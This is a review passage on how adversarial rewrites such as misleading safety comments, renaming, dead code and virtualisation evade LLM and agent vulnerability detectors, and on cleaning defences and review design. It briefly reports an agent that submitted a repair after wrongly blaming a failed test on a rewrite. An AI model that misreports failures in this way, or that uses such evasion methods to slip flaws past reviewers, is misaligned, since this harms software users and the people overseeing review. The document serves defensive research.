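Replacing every name in the code with a standard one removes an attacker's choice of names using a single copy, whereas EnBecome disrupts that choice using 100 random copies. Standardising names is one of several defences that clean the code before detection and leave the detector unchanged.

Let N be the cleaning step, D the detector, and s a rewrite of a function x. If cleaning makes x and s(x) identical, then N(s(x)) = N(x), and so D(N(s(x))) = D(N(x)). The rewrite then can't change the detector's output, whatever D has learned and however long the attacker searches, which robust training doesn't guarantee. The output may still be wrong, though, and cleaning may remove something the detector needed.

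| Cleaning step | Rewrites it removes | Rewrites it leaves | Information it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip comments and inactive preprocessor text | Added comments, unused macros, disabled blocks | Renaming, unreachable branches, restructuring | Developers' explanations, and code or constants that another build uses |
| Give every name a standard replacement | Renaming | All others | The purpose of variables and of the project's own functions |
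| Keep only a slice of the program | Comments, and added code that does not affect the slice | Renaming, restructuring, branches that appear to control the slice | Any context the slicer wrongly leaves out |
| Have a second model replace suspicious names | None for certain, but most unnatural renamings | All except renaming | Original names in the code it changes |

### Stripping comments and preprocessor text

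Stripping stopped three of the five attacks that Sun and colleagues tested. The success rate of attacks that placed text in comments, unused macros or disabled blocks fell to zero on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeAstra, because the text never reached the models. Attacks that used names or unreachable branches worked as well as they did without stripping.

How much removing comments helps therefore depends on a model's other weaknesses. Text prepared on CodeAstra itself and placed in an unreachable branch succeeded 97.5% of the time, so removing comments could not raise that model's complete resistance above 2.5%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 13.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

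StarCoder2-15B might gain much more from stripping. Direct attacks through names and unreachable branches succeeded on 16.3% and 32.9% of its detections, so at least 50.9% should withstand both, compared with the 9.6% that withstood all five attacks. But Sun and colleagues did not test stripping on this model, and it may flag nearly everything, since its clean recall is 99%.

Stripping also changed verdicts on code that nobody had attacked:

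| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, out of 5,000 | False-positive rate on 500 safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,552 → 1,685 | 16.8% → 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1,121 → 1,179 | 11.0% → 9.6% |
| CodeAstra | 3,454 → 3,457 | 70.0% → 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 36.2% → 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Not reported | 54.4% → 56.2% |

Sun and colleagues count these changes against stripping because they make the detector's behaviour less predictable, but most of the changes are improvements. Llama's recall rose from 31.0% to 33.7%, but it also raised six more false alarms among the 500 safe functions. Qwen improved on both measures, and CodeAstra raised 33 fewer false alarms with almost the same recall. These are net figures, so Llama's gain of 133 detections could be a larger number of new detections minus some lost ones, and a defender should count both.

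Comments appeared in 57.0% of the functions and preprocessor directives in 12.8%. Removing directives is riskier than removing comments. If `read_packet` declared its buffer as `char buffer[BUF_SIZE]`, deleting the definition of `BUF_SIZE` would hide the size that `length` must not exceed. Deleting a block that is disabled in one build could also delete the flaw, because the block may be active in another build.

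Running the compiler's preprocessor with the project's build settings avoids much of this damage. It substitutes the constants and drops only the blocks that the chosen build disables, though the defender has to check each supported build separately. The comment remover must also follow the compiler's rules for where comments begin. A crude one would treat the `//` in `"http://example.com"` as a comment and delete the rest of the line.

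### Whether misleading comments work

Comments can also mislead a model with readable false claims, such as a statement that the code has passed a security review. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested such claims on 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. The table compares detection with no comments and with misleading ones.

| Model | No comments | Misleading comments | Detections lost / gained |
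|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 / 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 / 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 / 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 / 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 / 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But an attacker benefits from lost detections even if the model gains others. Llama 3.3 70B lost 12 of its 72 detections, an attack success rate of 17%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost 12 of 53, or 23%. Much of this may be random variation, since Thornton ran each model once per program with some randomness in its output. Running the models twice on the uncommented code would show how many verdicts change without any attack.

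The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. Even if the comments had hidden five vulnerabilities from a model and revealed none, the p-value would have been 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The comments were also all fixed in advance, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru found in *ALIBI* (2026) that comments adapted to the detector succeed far more often than a fixed one. Filtering out claims that the visible code could not confirm stopped over 97% of these adapted comments, but the test did not include a new attack adapted to the filter.

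#### Whether stripping harms weaker models

Thornton advises against stripping comments because doing so lowered detection by weaker models. The evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0%. Sonar Pro's rate fell by one percentage point, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rose by three to four points. The test did not include the three open-weight models, which were the weakest.

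Thornton suggests that stripping the comments removed helpful context, but the comments in these programs were misleading. Without them, DeepSeek Chat again scored 89.0%, as it had on the uncommented code. The four-point gap is the same size as the one Thornton had tested and found not to be significant.

Another part of the experiment gives a better idea of how much stripping comments might lower detection rates. Accurate comments, which explicitly warned of the vulnerability, raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 89.0% to 92.0%. Three of the other commercial models gained about one percentage point, and Sonar Pro gained nothing. Comments may matter more in large projects, where they can record facts that the function does not show, such as which lock its caller must hold.

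A defender can limit the harm from comments without discarding them by running the detector on the code both with and without comments. The defender flags the code if either run raises an alarm, so a misleading comment cannot hide a flaw that the model finds in the stripped version. In Thornton's test, this raised the overall detection rate to 96.1%, compared with 93.2% for stripping alone. It doubles the computation, and Thornton did not measure how many false alarms it adds.

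Telling the models to distrust comments has fewer drawbacks, and it reduced lost detections across the five commercial models from 14 to 4. It does not guarantee protection, because the misleading text still reaches the model.

#### The share of deceptive text and the size of the file

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports larger effects in a related task. The company added comments telling AI reviewers the code was safe to 100 malicious or abusive scripts from its own platform, then tested seven unnamed models on them. The models had to recognise malicious code rather than accidental flaws, so the size of these effects may not carry over to vulnerability detection.

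With 20 comments claiming the code was safe, one of the smaller models detected 67% of the scripts instead of 90%. Across all seven models, average detection fell from 67.3% without the comments to 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of a file. When they made up more than 25%, detection rose to 99%, apparently because so many safety claims looked suspicious.

File size probably explains part of this pattern. The same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models missed most large files anyway. They detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without the comments. In one group of files of similar size, a moderate number of comments raised detection by 4.9 points. The fall from 90% to 67% is stronger evidence that the comments had an effect, because both figures come from the same set of scripts.

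Cloudflare recommends removing comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones, but reports no test of either measure. Removing comments would not help with a script buried in megabytes of ordinary library code. Some models stopped giving readable verdicts when a file contained 1,000 deceptive comments. An automated check should hold such files for review instead of letting them pass.

### Replacing names with standard ones

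After standardisation, `read_packet` looks like this, whether its programmer called the parameters `packet` and `length` or `a` and `b`:

```c
void FUN1(const char *VAR1, size_t VAR2)
{
    char VAR3[64];
    memcpy(VAR3, VAR1, VAR2);
    FUN2(VAR3, VAR2);
}
```

Normalisation leaves the name `memcpy` unchanged because it identifies a library function with known behaviour. VulDeePecker standardised names in the same way in 2018 when preparing its slices.

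Numbering names in order of appearance can magnify the effect of other rewrites. If an attacker declares an unused variable at the top of the function body, every variable that first appears after it is renumbered. `VAR3` becomes `VAR4` wherever it occurs, for example, so one added line can change much of the body. Removing unused variables before numbering the rest would prevent this.

In *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, a master's thesis from Porto, Gonçalves (2025) added a normalisation step to a detector based on LLaMA 3.2. The step made the detector more resistant to changed names but lowered its overall accuracy. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples brought accuracy under attack close to its level on clean code.

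Normalisation could lower accuracy for at least two reasons. First, names like `VAR1` and `FUN2` are rare in the training data of a detector trained on ordinary code, though training it on normalised code should reduce that mismatch. Second, normalisation removes useful information from some names. Developers often wrap dangerous library calls in functions of their own, and renaming such a wrapper `FUN2` removes any clue to what it does that its original name provided.

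Some of the lost accuracy may not have been useful, however. Names that only identify flaw-prone projects can raise a benchmark score without helping the detector find flaws in new projects. Testing on projects absent from training would help to show how much of the loss matters.

### Keeping only the relevant code

Slicing can remove much more text than the other methods. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, use two fine-tuned language models and the program-analysis tool Joern:

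1. A model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reads the code and writes a query for paths along which a flaw might arise.
2. Joern runs the query on a graph of the program's syntax, control flow and data dependencies, then adds the variables that appear on the same lines as those paths.
3. Joern traces backwards to find the code that affects the paths and variables, and keeps only that code.
4. A second model, based on QwQ-32B-Preview, labels the resulting slice as vulnerable or safe.

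Slicing removed 68% of the code on PrimeVul and 91% on ReposVul, whose samples span several functions. Accuracy on PrimeVul was 72.5% with slicing and 48.8% when the second model read the full code. This comparison is biased towards slicing because the second model had trained only on slices.

Lekssays and colleagues also tested the classifier on rewritten code. The false-positive rates below follow from their reported precision and recall, since the test sets contain equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples.

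| Rewrite | PrimeVul recall | PrimeVul false-positive rate | SVEN recall | SVEN false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 0% | 95.3% | 75% |
| Rename parameters | 47.5% | 0% | 69.8% | 57% |
| Add code that never runs | 32.5% | 0% | 62.8% | 37% |
| Move the body into a new function | 67.5% | 32.5% | 86.8% | 61% |

On SVEN, a collection of real security fixes, adding dead code lowered recall by 32.5 points, but accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2% because false alarms fell even further. Lekssays and colleagues call moving the body into a new function the most disruptive rewrite, but dead code reduced recall more on both datasets.

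The researchers applied the rewrites to the slices, so these results do not show how well slicing protects a detector. A real attacker would rewrite the source code before it was sliced, and the slicer might then remove the added code or be misled by it. The model that writes the queries reads the original text, including its names and comments, so an attacker could also try to steer that model away from the flaw.

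Slicing can remove a dead branch if the code being kept doesn't appear to depend on it. A slicer can drop an unreachable block at the end of `read_packet` because nothing else in the function depends on it. But `if (0 == 1) return;` before the `memcpy` call appears to decide whether the copy happens, so a slicer that follows control flow without evaluating the condition would keep it.

Slicing can also cut out the flaw by mistake. Three security experts examined the queries for 25 samples that LLMxCPG had misclassified. In 40% of these cases, the query targeted a different type of weakness, and in another 32% it targeted the right type but omitted necessary context. The approach covers only certain memory flaws, and its query model was fine-tuned on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. A 3 MB script is far longer, so this design would not solve the problem Cloudflare found with large files.

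### Having a second model repair suspicious names

Standardisation discards good names along with bad ones. EP-Shield, introduced in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, tries to replace only the names that look unnatural. It uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgements and repairs. The model rates the naturalness of a function's names from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 suggests an attack, and the model then replaces the unsuitable names with ones that fit the code.

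The researchers measured how often this corrected a vulnerability detector's verdict on saved renamings that had fooled it. "Known attacks" are the four used to build the training data.

| Detector | Known attacks, fine-tuned detector | Known attacks, EP-Shield | Unfamiliar attack, EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 87.2% | 87.3% |

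On known attacks, EP-Shield was only slightly better than adversarial fine-tuning for two detectors and no better for PLBART. Its main advantage was on the unfamiliar attack, where the fine-tuned detectors had dropped to between 66% and 82%. A cleaner that looks for unnatural names depends less on how an attack chooses them.

EP-Shield wrongly treated 3.9% of 1,000 clean samples as attacked. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 would increase this to 7.3%, but the lower cut-off misses some attacks. GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or more to 23% of the successful renamings that the Beam-Attack method produced against PLBART. If the cleaner repaired only code that scored 1 or 2, those renamings would reach the detector unchanged.

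All of these tests replayed earlier attacks. None of the reported experiments attacked the model again by searching for names natural enough to pass the cleaner. EP-Shield also leaves comments, dead branches and restructured code unchanged.

Another risk is that a language model rewriting the code might change more than the names and accidentally repair or move the flaw. A defender can check for this by standardising the names in both the original and the rewritten code. If the two versions still differ, the model has changed something else, and the defender should reject its output.

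### Testing the cleaner with patched twins

A cleaning step should make rewrites of the same function look alike while keeping a vulnerable function distinct from its patched version. If the step turns both versions into identical text, no detector can classify both correctly. The share of pairs that become identical therefore sets an upper limit on the share that any detector can get right, and an evaluator can measure this limit without running a detector.

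Each method can make the vulnerable and patched versions of the code identical. If a patch changes only a constant in a macro, removing preprocessor directives deletes the fix. If a patch replaces one variable with another, giving every variable the same neutral name hides the change, whereas numbered names usually preserve it. A slicer that leaves out a newly added length check also hides the fix.

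To measure evasion, the evaluator should rewrite the source, clean it, and then run the detector. The test should include combinations of rewrites, such as a renaming plus an added variable, because a cleaner that removes one rewrite may fail when it is combined with another. The evaluator should also clean the code before measuring recall on unrewritten code and the false-positive rate, since the detector will run on cleaned code in use.

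## How robust larger models and agents are without special training

Larger models and agents often find more flaws in ordinary code, but published tests show that they miss many of those flaws when someone rewrites the code without changing its behavior. These results give little reason to expect that a large enough model would make robust training, ensembles and code cleaning unnecessary.

### Six language models and one small classifier

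Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six prompted language models with the small code transformer UniXcoder in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI models for code. They fine-tuned UniXcoder on BigVul and took the test functions from the same dataset, using 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions for each of C and C++.

They then applied six fixed types of rewrite, three of which gave variables or functions misleading names. The other three added a safe use of a risky library function, a sanitising call that left the flaw in place, or a macro that gave dangerous code a safe-looking name. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% would count as −10%.

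| Model | Reasons before answering | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | No | −6.1% |
| o3 | Yes | −13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | −19.1% |

Accuracy on clean code did not predict robustness. Gemini had the highest clean F1 of the six language models and lost the most, while UniXcoder had the highest clean F1 overall and lost the second least. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a defender can't infer robustness from clean accuracy. Reasoning did not help either. The three reasoning models lost an average of 15.4%, and the three that answered directly lost 12.7%.

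GPT-4o ranked first for robustness, but Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to its low clean accuracy in one of the renaming tests, which left little room for accuracy to fall. On C++ code, its average accuracy across four of the rewrites rose by 6.7%.

UniXcoder reached an F1 of about 0.85 on unmodified code, against 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models, but this advantage may not carry over to other code. It had trained on BigVul, where Risse and colleagues' word-count classifier reached 0.86.

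The experiment doesn't show how many vulnerabilities an attacker could hide, because the averages include rewrites of safe code. The paper's descriptions of two renaming tests are inconsistent with its sample counts about which test used vulnerable functions.

### Size, reasoning and obfuscation

Obfuscation is rewriting meant to make code hard to understand. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, a different group from the one behind ZigZag, sorted 19 techniques into three classes:

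- Layout techniques change names, comments, formatting or the choice of language constructs.
- Data-flow techniques change how a program encodes, stores or accesses its values.
- Control-flow techniques change the branches and the order in which the code appears to run.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply these techniques, in 12 groups, to 565 vulnerable files written in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for smart contracts. They tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families, the largest with 671 billion parameters. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw, even if it also reported flaws that weren't there.

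The evidence that models become more robust above a certain size is weak. Li and colleagues describe a boundary at about 8 billion parameters, with smaller models losing more detections and extra size helping little above it. But only two of the models with a known size fall below the boundary, and both are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the difference could come from the family rather than the size. Li and colleagues also write in their summary of findings that models with 8 billion parameters or more were often less stable under obfuscation, which points the other way.

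Reasoning models generally found more flaws in the original code than non-reasoning models did. But in the Qwen and Llama families, they were also more likely to miss flaws they had previously detected after the code was obfuscated.

#### How many detections disappeared

The paper gives lost detections as a share of all tests, including tests on files that the model had never got right. Dividing by the models' average success rate on the original files gives a rough attack success rate, which changes the picture:

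| Language | Average success on original files | Detections lost, share of all tests | Detections lost, share of original successes | Detections gained, share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | about 18% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | about 48% | 6.4% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | about 58% | 7.1% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | about 44% | 6.7% |

Solidity is the language least sensitive to rewriting when losses are measured as a share of what the models originally found, although Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most sensitive and that C and C++ are comparatively stable. The models made few correct detections in C, and an average rewrite removed more than half of them.

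The last column shows that obfuscation also helped the models find flaws they had missed. Deleting comments, for example, raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 83% to 88% on Solidity, from 17% to 22% on C, and from 24% to 29% on Python. Li and colleagues suggest some rewrites remove misleading surface cues. These gains don't offset the losses under attack, because an attacker can discard any version that makes the flaw easier to find.

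Some apparent gains may come only from models flagging code more readily. When the researchers counted any reported flaw as a success, renaming raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on C code from 39% to 80%. Every file in the benchmark was vulnerable, so the test can't distinguish better detection from a tendency to flag all strangely named code.

The most damaging technique was virtualisation, which replaces ordinary code with custom instructions and a small interpreter that runs them. It hid about 80% of the flaws that models had found in C and C++. On C, it cut DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 29% to 5% and GPT-4o's from 16% to 3%. Mixing programming languages within a file was the next most damaging, hiding around 75% of the flaws models had found.

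Part of the effect of virtualisation could come from faulty rewrites. The C files averaged 256 lines, and GPT-4o had to rebuild each as an interpreter with its own instructions, so it may sometimes have removed the flaw by accident. Virtualised code would also look odd to a human reviewer.

#### Understanding code without looking for flaws

Strong models can often work out what rewritten code does. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate short programs into Python, then tested the translations. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the original programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 88.3% and 90.5%.

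These results do not measure vulnerability detection. Wen and colleagues mention security review only as a workflow where similar problems are likely. Translation requires a model to reproduce what a function does, while detection requires it to notice an input the programmer overlooked. The test programs were also short, self-contained exercises, and the rewrites did not include virtualisation or flattened control flow.

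Six of the seven models translated fewer programs correctly when they first tried to restore the obfuscated code to a readable form. For GPT-4.1, restoration fixed 69.8% of the translations that obfuscation had broken but broke 8.4% of those that were still correct. Far more translations were still correct than broken, so its overall success rate fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. A security team that has a model clean up code before review could lose correct detections in the same way.

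### Typical loss and worst-case loss

These figures can't be ranked against results from optimised attacks, as GPT-4o's results show. It lost only 4.4% of its accuracy in Wu and colleagues' test. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, only 13% of its correct detections survived all five attacks with optimised text, even though they had prepared the text on another model. The code and prompts also differed, but the main difference is that the first number measures lost accuracy, while the second measures the share of correct detections that survived every attack.

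A fixed set of rewrites measures typical loss, because nobody chooses the rewrites for their effect on the detector. In an optimised attack, the attacker searches for an edit that evades the detector, so the result is closer to the worst case. Suppose each of 12 fixed rewrites has a 10% chance of hiding a given flaw. The average loss is 10%, but if the outcomes were independent, an attacker who could try all 12 would succeed 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of the time. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers that figure, but searching over thousands of edits raises it.

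A model with a low loss under fixed rewrites can therefore still have a high loss under attack. GPT-5-mini did much better, with about 56% complete resistance, but it was tested on text prepared on other models, and its resistance could be lower under a direct attack.

### Agents that read a whole project

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex. The agents usually found more flaws than the single models, both before and after obfuscation. The paper is inconsistent about the agents' robustness. According to its detailed results, they lost very few detections, but according to its summary, obfuscation affected them almost identically to single models.

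The comparison between agents and single models favoured the agents. The researchers chose the 40 files on which obfuscation had changed the single models' results the most. Half were files on which those models had lost the most detections, so the single models were bound to look fragile on them. The agents also used newer models that the researchers had not tested without an agent.

In a smaller experiment, running a model inside agent software made no clear difference to its performance. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 alone with DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot on ten Python files, in their original form and under each of the 12 groups of rewrites. The model did better alone in four of these 13 conditions, better inside Copilot in three, and equally well in six.

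#### Models from the second half of 2026

The experiments above cover models released up to 2025. The best evidence for newer models is the October 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. They propose that software owners rewrite code to hide flaws from attackers' agents, but those agents have the same job as a defender's, which is to find the flaw in a project and produce an input that triggers it.

A coding agent applied 21 common types of refactoring, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, without regard to where the flaw was. The refactoring types came from real code histories.

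| Model and agent software | Original code | Average over 21 rewrites | Most damaging single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% | 12% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | about 22% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30.0% | 16.7% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | about 18% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20.0% | 11.5% | 3% |

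Mythos 5.2 lost 55% of its original success rate, the largest relative drop of any combination in the study. GPT-6 Sol's success rate on the original code ranged from 20.0% to 53.3% depending on the agent program, but it lost roughly 40% to 45% of that rate with each of the three programs.

The last column is closer to what an attacker could achieve, but it is not the worst case, because an attacker could pick a different rewrite for each project. It is also somewhat exaggerated, because each rewrite covered only 17 or 18 projects, so the lowest of 21 results will partly reflect chance.

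The rewrite that hurt detection most on average replaced C-style pointers with objects that manage memory automatically. Code in that style usually has fewer memory errors, so it may have looked safe to the agents even though the flaw was still there. Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

More computation did not close the gap between original and rewritten code. With four times the normal budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did 19.8 points worse on rewritten code. Reasoning raised its success rate on the original code from 20.0% to as much as 63.3%, but its success rate on rewritten code did not exceed 33.2% at any level of reasoning effort.

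The agent could not reliably undo the changes either. Zhu and colleagues told it which transformation they had used and gave it a separate budget to rewrite the project before looking for the flaw. Its success rose by 25.9 points on conventional rewrites, such as renaming and adding dead code, but by only 3.5 points on refactorings. Refactored code looks like any other code, so it shows no sign of what to undo.

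These results show that some of the newest agents are still sensitive to how code is written. They don't show how often a determined attacker could evade those agents, because the study didn't test rewrites optimised against them.

### Whether running the code solves the problem

Zhu and colleagues told their agents to read the source code without building or running it. In 80% of the failures they examined, the agent stopped after writing an input that triggered nothing. CyberGym, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, normally lets agents run the program. An agent that could do so would have seen that its input failed and could have kept looking.

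An input that triggers a flaw is strong evidence of that flaw because its effect doesn't depend on the code's names, comments or layout. If an input crashes the original program, it should also trigger the flaw in a valid rewrite. Zhu and colleagues used such inputs to check that their rewrites had kept the flaw.

An agent still has to read the code to find that input. Zhu and colleagues describe two consecutive versions of Mongoose, a networking library, that behave identically and contain the same flaw. The newer version moves part of the code into a helper function, which puts two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the older version, but in the newer one it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

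Running the code therefore removes false alarms more reliably than it reduces misses. Suppose a project has 100 flaws and an agent makes 60 reports, 40 of them correct. Running the code can eliminate the 20 false reports, but the 60 flaws the agent missed remain unfound unless the failed attempts lead the agent to them.

Some evidence comes from software repair agents that can run code. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 54 Python repair tasks. They ran each model in two agent programs and applied randomly chosen rewrites to the projects. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark.

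These drops are smaller than those in Zhu and colleagues' study, but the tasks, languages, models and rewrites all differ, so execution may not be the reason. A repair agent also starts with a description of the problem, whereas an agent looking for vulnerabilities may not know that one exists. Mahmud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because an attacker who could see the agent's results and adjust the rewrites would do more damage.

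Individual runs show how text can mislead an agent that has tools. Opus 4.5 searched a project for a keyword from the problem description and was misled by unused strings containing the same word. Kimi K2.5's incorrect repair failed a test, but the agent attributed the failure to a harmless rewrite and submitted the repair anyway. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 avoided the problem by finding the rewrites in the project's history and reverting them. That would not work if an attacker supplied code with no earlier, clean version.

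Fuzzing depends less on the source text, because a fuzzer runs the compiled program on different inputs and never reads names or comments. Restructured code can still slow it down, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that changed programs to hinder fuzzers. Many flaws also cause no crash. A missing permission check, for example, lets the program run normally while giving the wrong person access, so a test has to specify who should be refused.

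## Deciding how far code review can rely on a detector

Code review can use a detector to find accidental mistakes or to stop flaws that a hostile contributor tries to sneak in. Average recall fairly measures how well the detector finds accidental mistakes, because nobody wrote that code to get past it. Worst-case performance matters against a hostile contributor, who needs only one version of a flaw that the detector misses. A team can therefore have good reason to trust a detector to find accidental mistakes but not to stop deliberate attacks.

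### Finding honest mistakes

AI-assisted audits now find serious flaws in widely used software. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found one of them in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team independently found both a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

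According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing an issue from another audit. Nobody found a way to exploit it then, and the security team spent months unable to agree on a fix. Repairing it became the top priority in 2026, after reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz demonstrated an attack and made the full danger clear.

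This is good evidence that AI tools can find unintentional mistakes, but it is little guide to how they handle hostile code, because PHP's developers had not written their code to mislead a model. The auditors also had weeks to study one project and could test their suspicions by running it, whereas a review tool may have only minutes for each change. And an audit does not count the flaws it misses, so it gives no recall figure. Calif wrote that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix.

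#### How many alarms are right

Suppose developers change 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, and a detector has a recall of 80.8% and a false-positive rate of 8.4%. It correctly flags about 81 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags about 832 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only roughly one alarm in eleven is correct.

The same calculation for two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested gives a much worse result:

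| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 81 | 832 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 5,386 | 1.3% |
| CodeAstra | 69 | 6,930 | 1.0% |

CodeAstra's alarms would be right 1.0% of the time, the same as picking functions at random, so they would give reviewers no useful guidance. Sun and colleagues consider both models questionable as automatic checkpoints even when nobody is attacking them.

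The example detector is worth keeping despite its 832 false alarms. At ten minutes per function, reviewing its 913 alarms would take about 152 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000 functions. If reviewers recognise every flaw in the functions they check, they find 81 vulnerabilities, or 81% of the total, with 9% of the work. Removing the detector because it can be fooled would lose those 81 detections without making hostile code easier to find.

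PHP's security team also spends much of its time on reports that reveal no new vulnerability. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 published vulnerabilities since July 2026 against 106 closed reports. Some of those 106 were duplicates of reports already in the queue rather than false alarms. Ruling out a crash that nobody can reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses an OpenAI model to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person tries to reproduce each problem and decides whether it is a vulnerability.

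### When the author chooses code that passes

An author could add five deliberately vulnerable functions to the 10,000, testing each one on the detector and submitting only versions that it passes. The detector would still catch 81 of the 100 accidental flaws, but none of the five deliberate ones. Overall recall would fall only from 80.8% to 77%, which a team could easily overlook. Yet the five functions would make up about a fifth of the 24 vulnerable ones that get through, and their author would already know how to exploit them.

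The 80.8% was measured on code written by people who weren't trying to evade the detector. When a hostile author submits only vulnerable code that the detector misses, its recall on that author's submissions is zero, even though its weights haven't changed.

An attacker may not need to rewrite flagged code to get a flaw past the detector. If the detector misses 19.2% of flaws, someone who tries unrelated flaws one at a time will need about five attempts on average to find one it misses. Sun and colleagues study an attacker who starts with code that the detector already flags, and they do not determine whether writing a new flaw that it misses would take less effort than rewriting that code.

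A more robust detector is also less reliable when a code author can choose among several flaws. About 56% of GPT-5-mini's detections survived all of Sun and colleagues' attacks, the highest share among the models they tested. If the outcomes are independent, a code author with three flagged flaws could still hide at least one of them 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³).

Evasive edits also may not cause a burst of false alarms that would warn the defender. When Sun and colleagues applied their edits to 500 safe functions, each model still passed every function it had passed before the edit.

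### Adviser or automatic gate

An advisory detector shows its findings to a reviewer, who decides what to do. An automatic gate blocks the changes that the detector flags and merges the rest without human approval. Automatic approval helps a hostile author, who can test a flaw against the detector before submitting it. If reviewers would catch 40% of deliberate flaws without a detector, they still catch 40% with an advisory one, provided that they don't become less careful when it reports nothing. With an automatic gate, they catch none of the flaws that the detector passes.

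In the earlier example, a gate that automatically blocked every flagged change would stop ten safe changes for every vulnerable one. Developers would need a way to appeal, so people would end up reviewing the blocked code anyway. A narrower gate could block a change only when a test reproduces the flaw, and send unconfirmed alarms to a reviewer.

An advisory detector has its own weakness, because an attacker can try to overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Wu and colleagues describe these as forging attacks. If reviewers have time for 913 alarms and an attacker adds another 913, a random half of the alarms will go unread, including about 40 of the 81 correct ones. Capping how many alarms one contributor can add to the shared queue would limit the damage.

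#### What the toolmakers recommend

Makers of AI review tools mostly leave the final decision to people. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, the tool comments on pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) but does not approve or block them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". The company reports that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool. This suggests the tool is useful to reviewers, but it does not measure recall.

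OpenAI takes a similar position on repairs. Its *Codex Security* describes a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment, and proposes patches for people to review. The tool does not change a project's code on its own.

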